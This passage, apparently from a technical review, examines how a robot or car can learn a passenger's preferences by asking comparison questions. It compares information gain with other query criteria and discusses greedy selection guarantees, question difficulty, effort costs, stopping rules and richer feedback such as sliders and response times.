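In the driving simulator, participants rated the information gain questions as significantly easier (p < .005) and could more often tell the two drives apart (p < .05). At the end, the car made two drives, one from the weights it had learned with each method. Participants agreed on average, again on a scale from 1 to 7, that the information gain drive matched their preferences better (p < .05).

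The tossing results were similar, with a stronger difference in how often people couldn't tell the options apart (p < .005). With the real robot, people again found the information gain questions easier (p < .005), but the study reports no significant difference in telling the options apart. These participants also didn't compare the final behaviour, because planning the arm's movements would have taken too much computation, so the evidence that people prefer the resulting behaviour comes only from the two simulations.

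The ease ratings are the more convincing result because they agree across three quite different tasks, and participants couldn't tell which method had produced each question, so they couldn't favour one. Their exact statistical significance is less certain because the researchers used a test meant for two separate groups, although the same people rated both kinds of question. If the researchers also treated each person's 15 related ratings as independent, they overstated the evidence.

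The comparison of the final drives is weaker evidence. It rests on one judgement from each of 15 people. They apparently all rated a statement that the information gain drive was better, and people tend to agree with statements put to them, which would favour information gain. Swapping the two drives in the statement for half the participants would have been safer.

Participants who had just ranked the features were also better prepared than most passengers would be. A passenger who has never thought about lane position or following distance might answer less consistently, and both methods would perform worse.

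The comparison also includes only one other method, volume removal. It was popular at the time, but its flaw makes it a weak rival, so beating it doesn't show that information gain is the best choice. People didn't answer any random questions, which the simulations suggest they would have found nearly as easy as those chosen by information gain. Dorsa Sadigh's laboratory at Stanford, which ran the study, had also worked on volume removal. In their 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues list the small number of rival methods as a limitation.

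Some independent support comes from outside robotics. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) tried to find which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. Each question offered a choice between two lotteries, whose possible outcomes were losing 10 dollars, no change, and winning 10 dollars. They simulated the answers with the same softmax model that roboticists use for choices between drives.

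In tests on 1,000 simulated people, choosing questions by information gain identified the right theory significantly more often than choosing them at random. Three other criteria did significantly worse than random. Uncertainty sampling selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict, so it uses only the first term of information gain. Generalized binary search, which is closely related to volume removal, selects questions to eliminate as much probability as possible. Value of information selects the question whose answer should most reduce the expected loss from the final decision.

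This experiment suggests that a car considering only its own uncertainty could do worse than one that doesn't choose its questions. Choosing between gambles is not much like choosing between drives, and telling four theories apart is easier than learning a continuous range of weights. But the experiment compared the criteria more broadly than the robotics study did, and a different group published it nine years earlier.

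### Is one question at a time good enough?

A car that uses information gain also chooses its questions greedily. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues gave this method the same guarantee as volume removal, but for information instead of volume. Under this guarantee, 23 greedy questions would gain at least 90 per cent of the information that the best ten could. The theorem assumes that the car chooses from a finite set of questions and that sampling causes no errors. A year later, Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the guarantee, writing that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular.

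Adaptive submodularity is stricter than ordinary diminishing returns because it requires that a question's expected value never rise, whatever the passenger answers in the meantime. If the passenger picks the first drive in question B, the car becomes 95 per cent sure they are hurried, and the expected value of a second question with the same stakes is 0.16 bits. If the passenger then picks the other drive, the car returns to even odds, and the expected value of a third such question rises to 0.72 bits.

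Averaged over both possible answers to the second question, the third is worth only 0.07 bits, so returns diminish on average. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) explains that this is enough to give a guarantee for a car that fixes its whole list of questions in advance. If answers are independent of each other once the weights are fixed, a greedily built list provides at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the information in the best list of the same length. The guarantee also applies to batches if the car scores all the questions in a batch jointly, which for ten two-way questions means considering 1,024 combinations of answers. A car that chooses each question based on earlier answers has no such guarantee. In 2024, Ellis and colleagues reported that nobody had yet found one for learning rewards from preferences.

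Without a proof, greedy questions could still work well in practice. Golovin and colleagues constructed a case in which they work very badly. Suppose a person belongs to one of 1,024 types and also has a hidden switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The aim is to find the type. Three kinds of test are available:

- One test reveals the switch.
- Ten tests each reveal one binary digit of the type's number, but reverse it if the switch is off.
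- A further 1,024 tests each check for a single type.

The best strategy is to reveal the switch and then read the ten digits, which takes 11 tests. A greedy method never finds this strategy, because the switch alone gives no information about the type, and neither does a digit without the switch, so both have an information gain of zero. Checking a single type has a tiny information gain, so the greedy method checks one type after another and needs about 512 tests on average. The ratio of greedy tests to optimal tests grows with the number of types.

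*Learning-To-Measure* (2025) gives a medical example of the same problem, in which a chest X-ray is informative only after the doctor has seen an electrocardiogram. For the problem to arise in a car, something unknown would have to distort all of a passenger's answers in the same way. Suppose that half of all passengers misread the screen and always press the button for the drive they don't want. Neither question B nor question C alone would then reveal anything about whether a passenger is hurried or cautious, but C would show whether they had misread the screen. Together the two questions are worth about 0.7 bits, but a greedy car would assign no value to either.

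A misreading rate of one half is unrealistically high, though. If one passenger in 20 misread the screen, question B would provide 0.55 bits on its own, and the car would ask it. Most preference-learning systems also assume that answers are independent once the weights are fixed. Under that assumption, two questions that provide no information separately also provide none together, so according to its own model, the car can't miss a useful pair by judging questions one at a time. Golovin and colleagues' example therefore shows what could go wrong if engineers made the model of the passenger more realistic, not that choosing questions greedily works badly with the standard model.

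*Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) distinguishes noise that varies each time someone repeats a question from noise that stays the same. Repeating the question averages out only the first kind. A passenger who misunderstood a question, or who always prefers whichever drive comes first, will probably give the same answer again.

One remedy is to count information about the distortion as valuable in itself. In the example with the misread screen, question C would then be worth 0.98 bits, and the car would ask it first and B next. The fast approximation that Bıyık and colleagues used for an unknown threshold δ works this way. But the car may waste questions on details that don't matter. Golovin and colleagues give a second example with *n* possible hypotheses, in which a single test would settle the only distinction that matters, but a method that tries to identify the exact hypothesis takes about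 *n*/2 tests.

Their own solution, called EC², avoids both problems. It draws a line between every two hypotheses that belong to different types, and gives the line a weight equal to the product of their probabilities. A test cuts a line when its result rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. The method always picks the test that it expects to cut the most weight. This score is adaptive submodular, so a guarantee holds even if the noise is correlated:

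expected number of tests ≤ (2 ln(1/p) + 1) × the best possible

where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis.

Because EC² can be slow when there are many kinds of noise, Golovin and colleagues developed a fast approximation. It scores a question by how much the answer is expected to increase the sum of the squared probabilities in the belief. For the hurried and the cautious passenger at even odds, the scores are 0.41 for question B, 0.27 for the motorway merge, 0.001 for question A and zero for question C. Information gain ranks them in the same order. In the lottery experiment, the approximation did significantly better than information gain when each theory had fixed parameters, and marginally worse when the parameters were uncertain. It would be worth testing in a car, but these results give little reason to expect a large improvement.

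The guarantee for EC² is also too loose to be of much use to a passenger. With 1,000 equally likely sets of weights and error-free answers, the limit is about 15 times as many questions as the best strategy needs, or 150 questions if the best strategy needs ten. Noise loosens the guarantee further, because each possible pattern of mistakes counts as a separate hypothesis. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) adds that with noisy answers, even asking every available question may not remove all doubt. A much better guarantee is unlikely, because unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. An engineer choosing a criterion will therefore learn more from testing it on simulated passengers and then on real ones.

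## What makes a question easy for a person

Bıyık and colleagues didn't add anything to information gain to make its questions easy. They argue that it already favors easy questions, because it penalizes a question if the choice model predicts that the person would be unsure of the answer. If people find those same questions hard, a car that chooses questions only for their information gain will end up asking easy ones. The ease ratings from 2019 fit this argument, but a comparison between two criteria can't show how closely the model's uncertainty matches the effort people feel.

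The first step of the argument is correct, but the question with the highest information gain may still be hard. Suppose the car has narrowed the passenger down to two similar candidates, one with weights of 1.6 on progress and 1.4 on the gap, the other with these reversed. Question B, which trades 30 metres of progress for 30 metres of gap, would now yield only 0.06 bits, and each candidate would pick their preferred drive just 65 per cent of the time. If the road allows no larger trade, B may still be the most informative question available, so the car would ask it. A car that chooses questions by information gain therefore tends to ask easy ones early and harder ones later, which agrees with the simulations, where this method prevented mistakes mainly at the start.

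A formula can't settle which questions people find easy. In the standard model, a question is hard only if the two drives differ little in reward. The model doesn't account for how long the drives last, how many features differ between them, or whether they are alike enough to compare. A trade of 30 metres leaves the hurried or the cautious passenger with 0.28 bits of uncertainty, a trade of 60 metres with 0.02 bits, and a trade of 100 metres with almost none. The car will therefore make the differences as large as the road allows, and real passengers may find some of the resulting drives harder to compare.

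### When the options are about equally good

The evidence for the model is strongest when the differences are small. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured how often people are unable to choose. Five people judged 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot. A reference video showed how the robot should walk, and for each pair the participants said which clip was closer to it or answered "can't decide". The clips varied in the height and tilt of the robot's body, with five values of each, and participants had to consider both.

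Because the target was fixed, the researchers could calculate how much better one clip was than the other:

difference = | error of the first clip − error of the second clip |

The error adds up how far the height and the tilt are from the target, each as a fraction of its range, and divides the total by √2. When the difference in error between two clips was small, people answered "can't decide" about 60 per cent of the time. When it was above 0.4, all five people could always decide. That is a large difference, since no pair in the study could differ by more than 0.57. For example, a perfect clip and one in which the body is 16 centimetres too high and tilted by 4 degrees differ by 0.42. When people did choose, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time at every level of difference.

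These results give limited support to the second step of the argument. Two clips can look different and still be hard to choose between, for example if one has the wrong height and the other the wrong tilt. The standard model captures this because it compares the clips' totals. If the model also includes the "about equal" answer, a threshold δ of about 1.4 would reproduce the 60 per cent figure for equally good clips.

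But the study had only five participants, and matching a reference video is different from working out one's own taste. Participants could also weight height and tilt however they liked, while the researchers' measure weighted them equally, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable. Every pair with a difference above 0.4 contained a clip that matched the target exactly or nearly, so the study can't show what happens when two clips are very different and neither is close to what the person wants.

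Kadokawa and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't rely on the choice model. Their software learns from "can't decide" answers to predict which pairs people will be able to judge, and it favours those pairs. It also retrains the robot from scratch in each round to make the clips more varied. With simulated annotators, whose thresholds came from the human study, it needed about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods, though that still meant hundreds. Favouring the easiest pairs too strongly made learning less efficient, because the software then chose from too narrow a selection. A car could learn from "about equal" answers in the same way, but it would have to collect them from volunteers, because one passenger won't give enough.

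### When neither option is close to what the person wants

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that people answer unreliably when the options are nearly identical or so different that there is no common ground for comparing them. In its model, each person has an ideal point, such as a favourite gap to the car ahead, and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

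Write d₁ and d₂ for the squared distances of the two options from the ideal. Earlier models of this kind often use a constant amount of noise, so only d₂ − d₁ matters. Nadagouda and colleagues assume instead that a person misjudges each distance by an amount that grows in proportion to it. If the two errors are independent, their combined size is proportional to √(d₁² + d₂²), and dividing the difference by this gives

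P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d₂ − d₁) / (σ√(d₁² + d₂²))))

where σ sets the overall noise.

The table compares the two models for a passenger whose ideal gap is 50 metres. The new model has σ = 0.25, and the older one has a noise parameter of 1, with distances in units of ten metres. In every pair, the first gap is closer to the ideal.

| Gaps offered | Picks the first, constant noise | Picks the first, noise that grows with distance |
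|---|---|---|
| 45 m or 65 m | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 80 m or 81 m | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 20 m or 85 m | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 50 m or 51 m | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The third row shows the main difference. In the older model, a passenger choosing between gaps of 20 and 85 metres is almost certain to pick 20, because 85 is much further from the ideal. In the new model, the passenger dislikes both gaps and often hesitates. This seems more realistic, and it would stop a car from always offering the most extreme drives it can find.

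The last row shows a problem with the new model. Its prediction depends only on the ratio of d₁ to d₂, so if one option is exactly ideal, the predicted choice is equally easy however close the other option is. If a passenger's ideal is 50 metres, the model predicts that they would choose between 50 and 51 metres as confidently as between 50 and 100, although nobody could see a one-metre difference from the back seat.

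The method chooses the pair of options with the highest information gain. The midpoint of that pair is the current best guess of the person's ideal, and the options lie on either side of it in the direction where the belief is most uncertain. Each option's distance from the midpoint is roughly the spread of the belief. If the car estimates the ideal gap at 50 metres, give or take 20, it will offer 30 and 70, which is a good question. Once it has narrowed the estimate to 50 metres, give or take one, it will offer 49 and 51, which a passenger could hardly tell apart. Adding a smallest perceptible difference, as the "about equal" model does, should fix this.

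Nadagouda and colleagues report good results in three tests. The first used simulated people whose ideal points lay in a four-dimensional space. The method found those points more accurately than random questions or an earlier method did, though it had almost no advantage over the earlier method when there was little noise. The second test used recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts to learn the preferences of three real people, one at a time. A faster version of the method predicted choices about as well as a search through every available question. In the third test, an automated judge compared the paths of a simulated wheeled robot, and the method found the best settings for the robot's controller.

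These tests show that the method finds good questions quickly. The idea that people hesitate over very unlike options is plausible, but it is still an assumption, because nobody rated how hard the questions were and the researchers didn't check whether the new formula predicts human answers better than the old one.

### Drives that make sense to the person watching

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that felt effort differs from modelled uncertainty. They asked real people to rate questions from several methods. Their own method, CRED, samples sets of weights from the robot's belief, keeps the ones that differ most from each other, and finds the best trajectory for each, so every option is one that some plausible person would want. It then picks the pair with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in different imagined surroundings, such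 as a table with its objects rearranged, to find the setting that gives the most informative pair.

In the user study, 25 people answered questions about two tasks. In one, a robot arm carried coffee across a cluttered table; in the other, a delivery robot chose a route through city streets. Each participant answered six questions per task with each of three methods, and saw the trajectories as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene. To compare the learned reward with the true one, the researchers told participants what to prefer (keep the coffee away from electronics, and stay off asphalt).

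The first comparison method, RR-DR, also selects questions by information gain, but from random trajectories in random surroundings. The second, MBP, follows the average of the robot's current belief with some random variation, and never changes the surroundings. The table gives the medians. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned and the true reward.

| | CRED | RR-DR | MBP |
|---|---|---|---|
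| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Accuracy, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

CRED was significantly better than both other methods on all these measures, except that its advantage over RR-DR in accuracy on the table task was not significant.

CRED and RR-DR use the same criterion and the same choice model, yet people rated their questions 1.5 points apart. This gap could still be consistent with the argument that information gain leads to easy questions, because CRED searches more thoroughly and may have found pairs with higher information gain, where the model predicted less hesitation. That explanation doesn't work well for the street task, though. RR-DR learned about as accurately as CRED there with simulated people, who answer exactly as the model predicts, but did clearly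 worse with real people.

Tung and colleagues suggest this is because RR-DR's random trajectories don't have to reach the destination, which makes them harder for people to interpret. A computer can calculate the features of an aimless route as easily as those of a sensible one, but a person first has to work out what the robot is doing. The participants also knew what they were supposed to want, so they probably had trouble understanding the options. The ease ratings cover both tasks together, so they can't be used to check this for the streets alone, but the explanation is a good reason for a car to show only drives that some passenger would choose.

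Ease is not enough by itself either. People rated MBP's questions as slightly easier than RR-DR's, but the robot learned least from them.

In a smaller study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people answered questions about how a robot arm should carry a cup of coffee. All the questions were chosen by information gain. When the robot started with a better prior, it learned the reward significantly better from the same number of answers, but the participants' workload was practically unchanged (p = .985). Telling them which feature to look at did make answering easier. A study of 12 people could miss a modest effect of the prior, but the results suggest that effort depends a good deal on how much a person has to attend to at once.

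Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) go further in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, writing that information gain ignores ease altogether. This is true in their setting, where a robot asks about features such as colour or shape to find out which of several similar objects a person wants. Their calculation assumes that people always answer correctly, so the person's uncertainty is zero for every question and the second term drops out. Information gain accounts for how easy a question is only to the extent that the choice model does.

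They address this with an online survey of what people notice. The 1,200 participants looked at pictures of everyday objects, closed them, and ranked the objects' attributes by how memorable and useful they were. When two questions have the same information gain, the robot asks about the attribute that people ranked higher for that kind of object. A manufacturer could run a similar survey with driving clips to find out whether people notice harsh braking more readily than a small change in the gap. But the rule is very cautious because it only breaks ties, so the robot never picks a much easier question over one that is slightly more informative.

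None of these newer studies involved a car. The only ease ratings for drives come from the 15 people in the 2019 simulator study, who weren't asked why a question was hard. None of the studies compared short clips with long ones either, so it isn't known how a drive's length affects the effort of judging it.

### Charging for effort

Bıyık and colleagues provide a more flexible way to take effort into account. The car gives each question a cost and subtracts it:

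score = information gain − cost

The cost can represent the time it takes to answer, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. For the last of these, they suggest a formula that favours drives differing mainly in one feature:

cost = ε − (largest feature difference − second largest feature difference)

where ε is a basic charge for asking anything at all. If two drives differ equally in two features, the question costs the full ε. If they differ in only one, the car gets a discount equal to that difference.

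The discount needs careful scaling because it is in feature units, while information gain is in bits. The table shows this for a passenger who is equally likely to be hurried or cautious, with distances in units of ten metres. The third question offers 30 metres of extra progress with no change in the gap.

| Question | Information gain | Discount | Score with full discount | Score with a tenth of the discount |
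|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (30 m of progress for 30 m of gap) | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 − ε | 0.72 − ε |
| Motorway merge (30 m for 20 m) | 0.47 | 1 | 1.47 − ε | 0.57 − ε |
| Progress only (30 m for nothing) | 0.02 | 3 | 3.02 − ε | 0.32 − ε |

With the full discount, the car would ask the third question, which is very easy. It would learn almost nothing from the answer, since both passengers want more progress. With a tenth of the discount, it would choose B. The factor of a tenth is arbitrary, and an engineer would have to tune it. Rescaling the features helps make the discounts comparable with each other but doesn't convert them to bits.

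A question about a single feature is most useful when some people want more of that feature and others want less. Some passengers like to go faster and others slower, so a choice between two speeds can be simple and informative. But to learn how much gap a passenger would give up for progress, the car has to ask about both, and this penalty discourages such questions. Bıyık and colleagues tested the penalty only on simulated users, so they have no direct evidence that people find one-feature questions easier.

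Another option is to give the person's uncertainty more weight in the information gain formula. If it counts double, B scores 0.45 and the motorway merge falls from 0.47 to just below zero. This is simple, but it still relies on the choice model to measure difficulty, so it wouldn't help with the aimless routes that people found hard to interpret.

### When to stop asking

A cost also lets the car decide when to stop asking. Under Bıyık and colleagues' rule, the car asks the best available question unless that question's score is negative, in which case it stops.

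Suppose the car asks a question only if it expects to learn more than 0.1 bits from the answer, and no available question is better than one like B. It expects to learn 0.72 bits from the first question, so it asks. A new question with the same stakes would then give only about 0.16 bits, which is still enough for the car to ask again. If the two answers agree, a third question would give only 0.01 bits, so the car stops. If they disagree, the car is back at even odds and keeps asking. If the threshold were 0.2 bits, the car would stop after the first answer.

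The proof that the rule is optimal uses diminishing returns:

1. Suppose that even the best question costs more than it is worth.
2. The information from a list of questions is the sum of what each one adds to those before it.
3. On average, a question adds no more after others than it would if the car asked it now.
4. No question would cover its cost if the car asked it now, so the whole list must make a loss.

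Conversely, if some question scores zero or more, asking it doesn't lower the expected total, so there is no reason to stop asking.

The third step assumes that answers are independent once the weights are fixed. Suppose half of all passengers misread the screen, so that questions B and C are informative only together. Asking both would gain 0.5 bits, with a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, but the car would stop before asking either. The opposite error occurs when a passenger repeats an earlier answer. The car values the second question at 0.16 bits and asks it, but learns nothing from the answer.

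The proof also considers only lists that the car fixes in advance, whereas a real car can decide after each answer whether to continue. In the example with a cost of 0.2 bits, a second question loses 0.04 bits on average. But about 9% of the time, its answer contradicts the first, and a third question would then gain 0.52 bits after its cost. A car that asks a second question, and a third only after a contradiction, gains about 0.01 bits more than one that stops after the first answer. The rule therefore stops slightly too early here and is not strictly optimal. At a cost of 0.25 bits, stopping after the first answer is better than this plan. A loss of 0.01 bits hardly matters to a passenger, and the rule is much simpler than planning ahead.

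In simulations of all four of their tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that the rule stopped when the total information minus the total cost was close to its maximum, both with a constant cost and with the one-feature cost. In the studies with people, everyone answered a fixed number of questions, so the researchers didn't find out whether the rule stops when a real person would want it to.

### What a passenger's time is worth in bits

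The rule needs a value in bits, ε, for the time and effort a question takes, but people don't think about their time in bits. For the simulations, Bıyık and colleagues observed 100 simulated users and found the values of ε that would make the rule stop once the alignment score had levelled off. They then used the average for 100 new users. An ε chosen this way stops the questions when the car has learned most of what it can, but it doesn't take the value of a person's time into account.

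Measured times would be a better starting point, although they vary widely. Kadokawa and colleagues' participants took about seven seconds per answer. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants compared pairs of settings by watching recordings of a robot. They had completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons in a full set when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes, which is about 44 seconds per comparison. By then they were severely fatigued. Just watching two ten-second merges one after the other takes 20 seconds.

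If the penalty for seven seconds is 0.1 bits, then it would be 0.29 bits for 20 seconds and 0.63 bits for 44 seconds. With a penalty of 0.63 bits, even the first question like B would barely be worth asking. A constant penalty also leaves out fatigue, since the fortieth question is surely more of a burden than the first. The penalty could rise with each question, and the proof would still hold, because later questions would then be even less worthwhile. If the penalty might fall, perhaps because the car will soon be waiting at a red light, pausing could be better than stopping for good.

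A more basic difficulty is that a bit of information doesn't have a fixed value. On the motorway, a hurried passenger loses 4 units of reward if the car merges behind, and a cautious one loses 1 unit if it merges ahead. If the first answer to B suggested that the passenger is hurried, the car plans to merge ahead, and a second question like B can't change this plan. A contradictory answer would only return the car to even odds, and merging ahead would still be better because a hurried passenger would lose more from the wrong merge. If the first answer suggested that the passenger is cautious, the car plans to merge behind, and a contradictory answer would change the plan. The second question provides 0.16 bits in both cases, but it increases the expected reward only in this one, by 0.14 units per merge.

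This suggests measuring a question's value in units of reward instead. A saving of 0.14 units is worth about as much to the cautious passenger as 0.7 metres of extra gap, which can be compared with 20 seconds of watching clips. But when questions are scored one at a time, a question that can't change the plan by itself gets no credit for making the next one more useful. In Golovin and colleagues' lottery experiment, a criterion of this kind did worse than choosing questions at random. It may be better to choose questions by information gain and then measure, with simulated passengers, how much reward each additional question saves on the trips the car expects to make.

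The right number of questions would then depend on how long the car can use the answers. Saving the equivalent of 0.7 metres of gap isn't worth 20 seconds of anyone's time for a single motorway merge, but it might be for someone who owns the car and merges onto the same motorway every morning for a year.

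## Answers that tell the car more than a single choice

Passengers spend most of the time on a preference question watching the two drives, and their choice gives the car at most one bit of information. The car would learn more from each question, without the question taking much longer, if passengers said a little more about the drives they had already seen or if the car used more of the information in their answers.

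### Asking what decided the choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had a simulated car follow each choice with a second question: which feature was most responsible for your preference? With seven features to choose from, the answer can carry up to 2.8 bits. To learn from it, the car needs a model of how people answer:

P(feature) = exp(β × weight × difference) / sum of the same expression over all features

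where the difference is how far apart the two drives are on that feature, and β is a noise parameter for this kind of answer. People are most likely to name a feature that they care about and on which the drives differ a lot. (The weight has to count without its sign, as it does when Basu and colleagues fit β, or people would hardly ever name something they strongly dislike.)

The follow-up can make an uninformative question useful. In question C, the first drive is better on both counts, so everyone picks it and the car learns nothing from their choice. But with β = 1, the hurried passenger would name progress with probability 0.88 and the cautious one with probability 0.12. The car gains 0.47 bits from the follow-up answer, as much as from the choice in the motorway merge.

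Naming a reason helps much less when the drives trade one feature against another. In question B, the first drive is better than the second only on progress, so a passenger who picks it has already revealed the reason. Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are fixed. Picking the first drive and naming progress would therefore multiply the odds of "hurried" by 20 twice, to about 400, although both answers give the same information. They mention an alternative that would avoid this double counting, in which a feature is a likely reason only if it favours the chosen drive. With seven features, several could usually explain a choice, so naming one still adds information.

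Simulated people with 20 different sets of weights answered up to 40 questions about driving. With the follow-up, the car learned their weights faster and lost less reward when it acted on what it had learned, whether the answers were perfect or noisy. The test with perfect answers is the cleaner comparison, because the two methods had different noise levels in the noisy test.

Those noise levels came from a small pilot study. Unexpectedly, people's choices fitted a β of 1.6 when they only compared drives and 5.65 when they also had to name a feature. When one drive is better by half a unit, a person picks it 69 per cent of the time at the lower value and 94 per cent at the higher. Basu and colleagues think the questions may have been easier, because their method picks drives that differ in only a few features. People may also have started choosing by a single feature because they expected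 to have to name one.

Letting simulated people answer "I don't know" to the follow-up also helped. For one set of true weights, the probability the car gave to roughly correct weights rose from 0.6 to 0.8. When the car also took this possible answer into account in choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23. The researchers suspected that their selection criterion, volume removal, caused the drop. Because volume removal has failed in other ways, the test would be worth repeating with information gain.

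Ten students then answered 20 questions of each kind. In ten new traffic situations, each student saw one drive based on the weights from choices alone and one based on those from choices with reasons. They preferred the second 74 per cent of the time, and most found the follow-up useful. This is good evidence that reasons help, although the students gave twice as many answers with that method and the study doesn't report how long they took. The approach also needs features that a passenger can understand, such as distance to other cars, whereas a feature inside a neural network may have no name.

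### How much better?

A passenger can also say how strongly they prefer one drive. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the two buttons with a slider that runs from −1 (the second drive is much better) to 1 (the first is much better). Without noise, their model is

slider position = difference in reward / (α × largest possible difference)

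with anything beyond −1 or 1 cut off at the end of the slider. The largest possible difference is between the person's favourite and least favourite drives, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how readily they push the slider all the way. The car learns α along with the weights. The full model adds normally distributed noise and rounds to the nearest mark. If the only marks are −1, 0 and 1, the slider becomes a choice with an "about equal" option.

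Suppose a passenger pushes the slider to the end when the difference reaches 5 units. On the motorway merge, the hurried passenger would put it at 0.8 in favour of merging ahead, and a passenger with equal weights of 1.5 would put it at 0.3. Both would usually choose to merge ahead, so that choice raises the odds of "hurried" over "equal weights" by a factor of only 1.2. A slider at 0.8 raises them by a factor of about 270,000 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the paper's main simulation. The factor falls to 2.8 if the standard deviation is 0.35, the best-fitting value in a pilot study with three people.

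The researchers prove that, for the same questions and error-free answers, the worst possible mistake is never larger with a slider than with a choice. In a driving simulation with ten features, the slider also helped when answers were noisy. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, it raised the alignment score from 0.77 to 0.86 according to the paper's text, or from 0.79 to 0.90 according to its table. Random questions answered with a slider did almost as well as chosen questions with three possible answers. However, the car already earned 97 or 98 per cent of the possible reward with three possible answers, so the slider could add little.

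The studies with people showed the same pattern. In two online experiments with 18 and 14 participants, a robot arm learned how to serve a drink from ten answers of each kind. Weights learned from slider answers predicted further slider answers much better than weights learned from three-way answers did (p < .001), and a smaller check that mixed both kinds of answer gave the same result. But people did not rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher with the slider, and they found the slider harder to use. They rated its ease 3.8 and 3.6 out of 5 in the two experiments, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for three-way answers.

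For a passenger who will answer only ten questions, this looks like a poor trade. Wilde and colleagues argue that better predictions matter when a robot has to compare two imperfect drives. A car often has to do this, because traffic may block the merge its passenger would like best. However, none of the participants judged the robot in such a situation.

### What a fast answer says

The time a passenger takes to answer could reveal the strength of a preference with no extra effort. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a model from psychology called drift-diffusion. A person first spends a fixed time taking in the options. Evidence then builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier at *a* (pick the first) or −*a* (pick the second). This gives the same choice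 probabilities as Bradley–Terry with β = 2*a*, and it also predicts the time:

average decision time = (*a* / difference in reward) × tanh(*a* × difference in reward)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Dividing the average choice, coded as 1 or −1, by the average decision time leaves the difference in reward divided by *a*. Li and colleagues compute this ratio for each question and fit the weights to the results by linear regression.

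The table uses *a* = 0.5, which matches the choice probabilities in the earlier examples. Times are in the model's own units. The last column applies when a person answers the same question many times. It follows from the error limits the researchers derive for each method.

| Difference in reward | Picks the better drive | Average decision time | Answers without a time that one timed answer replaces |
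|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | at least 1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.151 | at least 3.3 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.083 | at least 34 |

Response times therefore add the most information when the choice is easy. In the question about 30 metres of progress alone, the passenger's choice gives only 0.02 bits. But the options differ in value by 6 units for the hurried passenger and 3 for the cautious one, so the cautious passenger would take nearly twice as long to decide. A single response time is still weak evidence, because individual times in this model typically differ from the average by more than half the average.

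Li and colleagues fitted the model to three sets of real choices and response times, none about driving, and then simulated each participant. Using response times reduced errors in finding the person's favourite option within a fixed total time. Not knowing how long people needed to take in the options made almost no difference.

Their estimator averages repeated answers to the same question, which a passenger would find tiresome. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, remove this requirement. They first make rough estimates of the reward and of the average time for each question, then find the reward that makes the square of this quantity as small as possible on average:

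choice − rough reward × (actual time − predicted time) − reward × predicted time

where both rewards are differences between the two options. The middle term adjusts for answers that took more or less time than predicted, and as a result small errors in the rough estimates largely cancel out. For weighted sums, the error of a method that uses only choices grows exponentially with the size of the weights, whereas the error of this one grows only polynomially. All the response times in their experiments were simulated, however, and followed the drift-diffusion model.

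Response times from real people have worked less well. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that each person answers faster when their preference is stronger, so it ranks each person's answers by speed and ignores the exact times. With simulated times, it needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as the standard method. It performed poorly with the times that 227 crowdworkers took to compare AI-written texts, and the researchers conclude that time was not a useful signal of preference strength in that dataset. The crowdworkers also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have obscured the relationship, so a simple question with two buttons could work better.

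Response times would be hard to interpret in a car. Clips of equal length would keep the viewing time constant, but many passengers will decide before the second clip ends, and the car can't observe when. A passenger who has to look up from the phone will answer slowly and seem nearly indifferent. A careless tap is worse, because its speed makes it look like a strong preference. Drift-diffusion can describe carelessness as a low barrier, but these methods assume that the barrier is the same for every question. Li and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes to filter out unreliable times. Until someone tests response times with real passengers, it seems safer for a car not to use them.

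### Driving first, questions afterwards

Passengers who sometimes drive the car themselves can give it much more than one bit at a time. Bıyık and colleagues use such demonstrations to form the starting belief:

starting belief ∝ prior × exp(β × total reward of all the demonstrations)

The noise parameter β can be lower than for choices, because people demonstrate less reliably than they choose.

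This formula is simple because it leaves out the softmax denominator, the total over all the drives the person could have made, but this omission can make it favour the wrong kind of passenger. Suppose someone demonstrates merging behind, with 220 metres of progress and a gap of 50 metres. With weights of length one and distances in units of ten metres, this drive has a reward of 21.9 for the hurried passenger and 14.3 for the cautious one. The formula would favour "hurried", though a hurried passenger almost never merges behind. Measuring each feature relative to the average of the two possible merges changes the rewards to −0.9 and 0.2, which correctly favours "cautious". Engineers who use the short formula should centre their features in this way.

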